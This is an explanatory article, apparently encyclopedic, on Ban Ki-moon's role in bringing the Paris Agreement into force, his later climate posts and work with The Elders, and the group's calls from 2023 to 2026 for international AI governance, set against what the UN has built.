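The agreement could take effect only 30 days after at least 55 parties, producing at least 55 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, had formally joined. To join, most governments had to sign the treaty, ratify it at home and then deposit a document with the UN. The Secretary-General receives these documents, so Ban had a reason to hold ceremonies, which gave governments a reason to join sooner. UN News' *After ‘year of breakthrough and horror,’ Ban urges greater collaborative action* (2015) reported that he had promised to "press world leaders to translate promise into practice".

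On 22 April 2016, the first day it was possible, 175 parties signed in New York. Fifteen of them, mostly small island states, also deposited their ratifications. The rest followed quickly:

| Date in 2016 | Who joined | Parties so far | Share of emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 April | 15 states at the signing ceremony | 15 | under 1% |
| 3 September | China and the United States | 26 | about 39% |
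| 21 September | 31 states at Ban's ratification event | 60 | about 48% |
| 2 October | India | 62 | about 52% |
| 5 October | European Union and several member states | more than 70 | over 55% |

Obama and Xi gave Ban their countries' documents for joining the Paris Agreement in Hangzhou, on the eve of a G20 summit. Ban's own event in New York, held during the General Assembly's annual leaders' meeting, more than doubled the number of parties in a morning, taking it past the required 55. But it added only about nine percentage points of global emissions, whereas China and the United States had added 38. The ceremonies worked best on small and medium-sized countries, but meeting the second threshold, 55% of global emissions, depended on the large ones.

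The Paris Agreement entered into force on 4 November 2016, less than eleven months after its adoption, whereas the Kyoto Protocol had taken more than seven years. The speed mattered because Americans elected Donald Trump president four days later. No country could give notice of withdrawal until the agreement had been in force for three years, and withdrawal took effect a year after notice. Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave, but it remained a party until 4 November 2020, the day after the next presidential election, and rejoined within months under President Joe Biden.

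### Ban's share of the credit

Ban told the Associated Press that no other leader had been raising climate change "without fail, all the time". This is largely true, because Hollande, Obama and Xi all came to the subject later or had other priorities, and Bush had left office. Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former prime minister of Norway, said of the agreement, "This is not a one-man show, but the one man is important." She was not a neutral judge, since Ban had appointed her one of his climate envoys in 2007. Obama telephoned Ban two days after the agreement's adoption to thank him for his leadership, and Ban stressed the American role in reply, according to Obama's *Readout of the President's Call With United Nations Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon* (2015).

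Others did more than Ban to shape the content of the agreement. The United States and China settled the hardest question, whether large developing countries would accept targets, before the Paris conference began. France ran the conference, and Fabius decided when to end the debate and declare a consensus. The UN climate secretariat in Bonn, under the Costa Rican diplomat Christiana Figueres, managed the negotiations and the texts between conferences. Ban had appointed her in 2010, after Copenhagen, and the appointment may have been one of his more useful decisions.

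Ban's contribution was to keep heads of government involved from 2007 onwards, including after Copenhagen, when many might have preferred to drop the subject. Countries would probably have reached some agreement without him, because by 2014 the United States and China both wanted one. It is much less likely that it would have come into force before the 2016 American election.

### The agreement since 2016

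Almost every country is still a party to the Paris Agreement. The main exception is the United States, which left again in January 2026, during Trump's second term. In 2024, the yearly average global temperature was more than 1.5°C above the pre-industrial level for the first time, although the agreement's 1.5°C goal refers to an average over decades.

Agreement at the climate conferences has become harder to reach. Xinhua's *Extended COP31 concludes in Türkiye without overarching deal* (2026) reported that COP31, in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November 2026 without an overarching agreement after nearly 48 hours of extra talks. The Turkish and Australian presidency had proposed an "Antalya pact" with no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. The EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected it in the final hours, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31*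 (2026).

Accounts differ on who was to blame for the collapse of the "Antalya pact" at COP31. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, accuse the EU of threatening to walk out over fossil fuels when many developing countries would have accepted the text. In The Elders' *Mary Robinson on COP31’s inability to deliver an agreement* (2026), Robinson, a former president of Ireland and a member of The Elders, blamed Saudi Arabia and Russia for obstructing any mention of fossil fuels, and rich countries for delaying on money. The Paris Agreement remains in force, and governments still have to submit plans under it. In Antalya they also adopted decisions on several narrower subjects. Outside the negotiations, about 80 countries backed a target of meeting 35 per cent of the world's final energy use with electricity by 2035.

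### Climate posts after the UN

Ban later led or co-led four climate bodies, none of which could give orders to governments. In April 2019 President Moon Jae-in made him chair of South Korea's new National Council on Climate and Air Quality. Its first task was to tackle the fine dust that covers the country in winter and spring. That autumn it proposed shutting down up to 14 coal-fired power stations from December to February and up to 27 in March, and the government adopted much of the plan. In 2020 the council also recommended that South Korea stop using coal power by 2045 at the latest. The council closed in 2021.

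Ban co-chaired the Global Center on Adaptation from 2018, a Rotterdam-based organisation that helps countries prepare for the effects of warming. He also led its sister body, the Global Commission on Adaptation, with Bill Gates and Kristalina Georgieva, then of the World Bank. The commission estimated in 2019 that spending $1.8 trillion by 2030 on measures such as storm warnings and stronger infrastructure could bring $7.1 trillion in benefits. Ban stepped down from the center in March 2026 and became its chair emeritus.

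His longest commitment was to the Global Green Growth Institute (GGGI), an intergovernmental organisation in Seoul that helps mainly developing countries grow their economies with less pollution. It has 55 member states. They first chose Ban as president of the assembly and chair of the council on 20 February 2018, and in October 2023 they extended his term to the end of 2025 (GGGI, 2023). On 31 October 2025, while the institute was still looking for candidates, the assembly decided that he would stay until it had elected a successor (GGGI, *Decision on the Election of President of the Assembly*, 2025). The council did the same for his post as chair. He therefore did not leave in December 2025, although some accounts say he did.

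Ban was still in office on 29 October 2026, when he told a summit in Seoul that countries which "move decisively today will be better positioned to compete tomorrow" (Jun, 2026, *Ex-UN chief urges green transition to drive growth, boost competitiveness*). The next day, the members announced that they had elected Mary Robinson to both posts for two years (Sustainability Online, 2026, *Mary Robinson named as new Global Green Growth Institute lead*). Her election ended his tenure under the terms of the 2025 decisions.

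## After the UN: other posts, The Elders, and how AI came onto their agenda

Before taking up these climate posts, Ban tried to become president of South Korea. The National Assembly had impeached President Park Geun-hye in December 2016, and an early election was likely. Ban flew home on 12 January 2017 and spent three weeks meeting voters and politicians without joining a party. He was trailing Moon Jae-in in the polls, and on 1 February he withdrew, blaming "fake news" and the selfishness of some politicians. Moon won the election in May.

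The attempt was awkward because of a 1946 General Assembly resolution, the same one that led the Security Council to put forward a single name for Secretary-General. The Assembly also declared in it that no government should offer a Secretary-General, "at any rate immediately on retirement", a post in which his confidential knowledge might embarrass other members, and that he should not accept one. The wording is advisory, and it is debatable whether an elected presidency counts as an offer from a government. Kurt Waldheim, an earlier Secretary-General, became president of Austria in 1986, more than four years after leaving the UN, whereas Ban would have taken office little more than four months after he left.

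He turned to international posts instead. In September 2017 the International Olympic Committee elected him chair of its Ethics Commission, which investigates breaches of the Olympic code of ethics and recommends penalties to the committee's executive board. In January 2018 he and former Austrian president Heinz Fischer opened a foundation in Vienna, the Ban Ki-moon Centre for Global Citizens, which trains young people and promotes the Sustainable Development Goals. That April he became chair of the Boao Forum for Asia, a yearly meeting of politicians and business leaders on the Chinese island of Hainan.

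### The Elders

The Elders are a charity registered in Britain whose members no longer hold public office. The group had eleven active members at the end of 2025, according to its *Annual Review 2025*. They talk privately with leaders, issue public statements and travel to conflicts. They lack a Secretary-General's convening power and depend on their reputations. Their chief executive, Alistair Fernie, wrote in the review that people often told him moral authority does not work on leaders who do not respect it. Others told him the world needed the group more than ever, and he saw truth in both.

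Ban joined The Elders in June 2017, when Kofi Annan was chair. According to the group, Annan welcomed him as a member from East Asia with a record of "global leadership and understanding of geopolitics". Annan died in August 2018, and Mary Robinson succeeded him that November. Ban became joint deputy chair with Graça Machel, Mandela's widow and a former education minister of Mozambique. Ban named human rights, climate change and equality as the causes he wanted to work on, according to the announcement reposted on the website Look to the Stars.

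Much of his work for the group concerned wars. In August 2022 he went to Ukraine with Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia, and met President Volodymyr Zelenskyy. In June 2023 he and Robinson visited Israel and the Palestinian territories. Afterwards they said they had heard growing evidence that the situation there met the legal definition of apartheid.

Ban's visit to Myanmar in April 2023 is the easiest to compare with his time at the UN. He met Min Aung Hlaing, the general who had seized power two years before, and urged the army to stop its violence, but it kept fighting. Ban had foreign aid to offer when he won his concession from Than Shwe in 2008, whereas in 2023 he had nothing to offer a general in return for giving up a war.

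### The Seoul statement of May 2023

When The Elders launched their strategy for 2023 to 2027, they named the climate crisis, nuclear weapons and pandemics as existential threats, but not AI. They also continued their older work on conflict. The former Mexican president Ernesto Zedillo wrote in *Reflections from the Elders' board meeting in Seoul* that "uncontrolled" AI had become much more prominent since the group's previous meeting, in London in October 2022. OpenAI had released ChatGPT between the two meetings.

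Ban hosted the Seoul meeting, which included a public discussion of Asia's carbon emissions with the Global Green Growth Institute and talks with President Yoon Suk Yeol. The meeting ended with a statement on AI, which Ban and ten other Elders signed. Zedillo thanked Ban for his hospitality but did not say who had proposed the statement, so Ban's part in drafting it is unknown. The signatories cited a warning that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had published on 30 May, so they finished their own text within a day or so of it.

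In the statement, The Elders accepted that AI could bring great benefits to health and education. But they argued that without global regulation, the speed of its progress "poses an existential threat to humanity". Their examples of catastrophe were an accidental nuclear launch and an engineered pandemic, so they saw AI partly as a new trigger for two dangers already in their strategy. They also feared that terrorists and governments would misuse it, and that it would damage democracy and human rights. They did not explain how an AI system might escape human control, though they noted "with alarm" that company heads admitted nobody fully understood the systems they were building.

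The Elders concluded that governments had let the internet develop under permissive rules, but that AI could do too much harm to be left to the industry. They also concluded that separate national rules would not be enough, and that no existing international agency had both the mandate and the expertise to take charge. They therefore encouraged one or more countries to ask the International Law Commission, through the UN General Assembly, to draft a treaty creating an international AI safety agency.

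The General Assembly elects the commission's 34 legal experts, who draft treaties. Governments then negotiate the text and decide whether to join. The advantage of this route is that no country has a veto in the Assembly, but it can be very slow. An AI treaty that followed the timetable of the International Criminal Court would take effect in 2036. The Assembly asked the commission to consider such a court in 1989, the commission finished a draft in 1994, governments adopted a treaty in 1998, and the court opened in 2002 without the United States, China or Russia.

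### The nuclear comparison

The Elders wanted to draw on the model of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. The treaty recognises five nuclear powers, which are also the five permanent members of the Security Council. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The IAEA's inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons, mainly by measuring the material, comparing it with each government's records and monitoring the sites with cameras and seals. If a government cheats, the agency can report it to the Security Council.

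A week before the Seoul statement, OpenAI's leaders had already suggested that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for the most powerful AI systems. In June, António Guterres, Ban's successor as Secretary-General, said he would favour such an agency.

Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a London research institute, replied that month that the nuclear model would not work for AI. The main difficulty is verification. Uranium and plutonium are scarce and radioactive, and a country needs large plants to produce them in weapons-grade form. An AI model is a file that anyone can copy once its developer has published it, and an inspector cannot count the copies. The same model may help one user design a drug and another design a poison, so no clear line separates civilian from military material. Private companies also build most advanced AI, whereas governments ran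 the early nuclear programmes.

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and have nuclear weapons, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Ban knew from the Korean nuclear talks of 1992 how inspections could fail. Many countries without nuclear weapons complain that the five nuclear powers recognized by the treaty have not kept their promise to disarm, and a treaty that gave special status to the countries leading in AI would invite the same complaint.

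Defenders of the nuclear comparison answer that inspectors could monitor the hardware. Training the most powerful models takes many thousands of specialised chips, which very few firms can make, and data centres that use as much electricity as a city, all of which are hard to hide. An agency could require companies to report large training runs and test the resulting models before release. This approach suits the most expensive new systems, but it does not help with models that are already public or with smaller ones that become more capable as methods improve. The nuclear approach is therefore more convincing for supervising the few companies at the frontier than for stopping the technology from spreading. The Elders did not say which of these aims they had in mind.

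### The texts of 2024

In February 2024 The Elders published an open letter with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology. Ban signed it as deputy chair. Other signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the businessman Richard Branson, and Mohamed ElBaradei, a former head of the IAEA. The signatories asked leaders to take "long-view" decisions on climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI.

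They were more cautious about AI than The Elders had been in Seoul. In the text The Elders published, they wrote that "we do not yet know how significant the emerging risks" of AI will be. They urged governments to "start to build the global governance needed", but did not mention a treaty or an agency. The difference may only reflect the number of people who had to agree on the wording. Robinson had not changed her mind. After governments and companies met at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, she complained in *Mary Robinson reaffirms The Elders' call for global governance of AI* that the promises made there were voluntary, and again called for an international safety body.

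That September, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on technology. It included plans for an international scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments. A group of experts appointed by Guterres also published its advice. The group did not recommend an agency yet, but thought governments might need one with powers of verification if the risks grew.

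In a response on 21 October 2024, Ban and eleven other Elders repeated that AI posed an existential threat without "meaningful and enforceable regulation" (The Elders, 2024). They welcomed the panel and the dialogue, and the experts' view that the UN should connect national and regional efforts. They did not repeat their request for a treaty and an agency, and had in effect moved from asking for a new institution to supporting the weaker ones that governments were prepared to accept.

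### What Ban has said himself

Ban has said little publicly about AI outside these joint texts. In September 2018 he gave a speech in Seoul on "human evolution" and the AI revolution, at a forum that also included the AI researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Former Secretary General Ban Ki-moon spoke about human evolution and AI revolution* reports the speech but doesn't give his arguments.

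His remarks at an Asian Institute of Management business forum on 11 November 2025 are better documented. He called AI a "powerful force" that could help with the Sustainable Development Goals, and he warned of bias, loss of privacy and lost jobs, according to InsiderPH's *Ban Ki-moon*. He wanted stronger digital governance, and told the audience, "AI is not replacing us." At the same event he described climate change as an existential threat, but he does not appear to have used that term for AI.

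Ban may have used a milder tone because he was addressing business leaders, and nothing he said contradicts the Seoul statement. Still, the evidence that he sees ungoverned AI as a threat to humanity and supports a treaty to prevent that threat comes from texts he signed with others.

### After his retirement

When Ban stepped down in June 2025, The Elders published a tribute, *Ban Ki-moon becomes Elder Emeritus*. In it, his colleagues praised his work on conflicts, climate action and nuclear disarmament but did not mention AI.

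In December 2025 Ban returned to the Security Council to speak for The Elders in a debate on the UN's future leadership. Governments had begun the formal search for Guterres's successor the month before, according to UN News (2025). In *The UN is only as strong as its 193 Member States*, Ban proposed that the next Secretary-General serve a single seven-year term. He argued that two five-year terms leave the holder "overly dependent" on the permanent members for reappointment. The present term length is only a custom, and the Assembly could change it.

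He also called for limits on the veto. He cited the Council's enlargement in 1965 as a precedent for reform: only one permanent member had voted for it, but all five later ratified it. He did not mention AI in the speech.

The Elders made AI a full programme only after he had left. Four of them reviewed the strategy with outside experts in Morocco in July 2025, and in October the board decided to add an AI programme to its existing ones on climate, pandemics, nuclear weapons and conflict. According to The Elders' *Artificial Intelligence*, they now want governments to work towards a "global norm-setting body" and to negotiate a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. A norm-setting body need not have inspectors, so this too is less than they asked for in 2023.

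The Elders published a call to action, *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*, in early 2026, no later than mid-April. Five Elders signed it, along with Bengio, Russell and nine other experts and public figures. They rejected the argument that technology moves too fast for governments to regulate. They asked for urgent action on military AI, surveillance, disinformation, and data centres' use of electricity and water. They called the biological, chemical and nuclear risks potentially "catastrophic" but did not use the word "existential".

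Ban did not sign the call. Neither did six of the eleven active Elders, including Machel and Zedillo, or any of the other Elders Emeritus, so his missing signature is no sign of disagreement.

### What the UN has built

AI has become a common subject at the UN. Three leaders raised concerns about it during the General Assembly's annual high-level week in 2017, the year Ban joined The Elders, and 135 did in 2026, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

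In August 2025 the Assembly created the two bodies that the Global Digital Compact had proposed. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence for all governments but does not tell them what to do. Guterres announced the appointment of its 40 members in New Delhi in February 2026 (*Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*). The other body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, at which every country can speak. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the UN launched it in New York on 25 September 2025. Governments held its first full session in Geneva in July 2026. The Assembly limited both bodies to non-military uses of AI, so neither covers the accidental nuclear launch that The Elders had feared.

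Guterres considers this insufficient. On 23 November 2026, at a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, he urged governments to develop within a year a framework for managing AI's risks that includes independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also wanted them to share information about serious incidents and near misses. The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and on common ways to "evaluate and verify risks" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which people trust because governments hold the makers to account.

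| The Elders' request, May 2023 | The position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| A treaty, drafted by the International Law Commission | No treaty; Guterres is asking for a risk framework within a year |
| An international AI safety agency | No agency; the scientific panel assesses evidence but cannot inspect companies |
| A joint response in place of separate national ones | A Global Dialogue open to every country, without power to make binding rules |
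| A share of AI's benefits for poorer countries | An appeal for investment from the Barbados summit, and a proposal there for shared pools of computing power |

The Elders supported the panel and the dialogue, but there is no evidence that governments created them because of the group's statements. The largest obstacle to anything stronger is the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies. At a Security Council debate in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, rejected any attempt by international bodies to centralise control of AI. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026 (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so his successor will have to persuade Washington.
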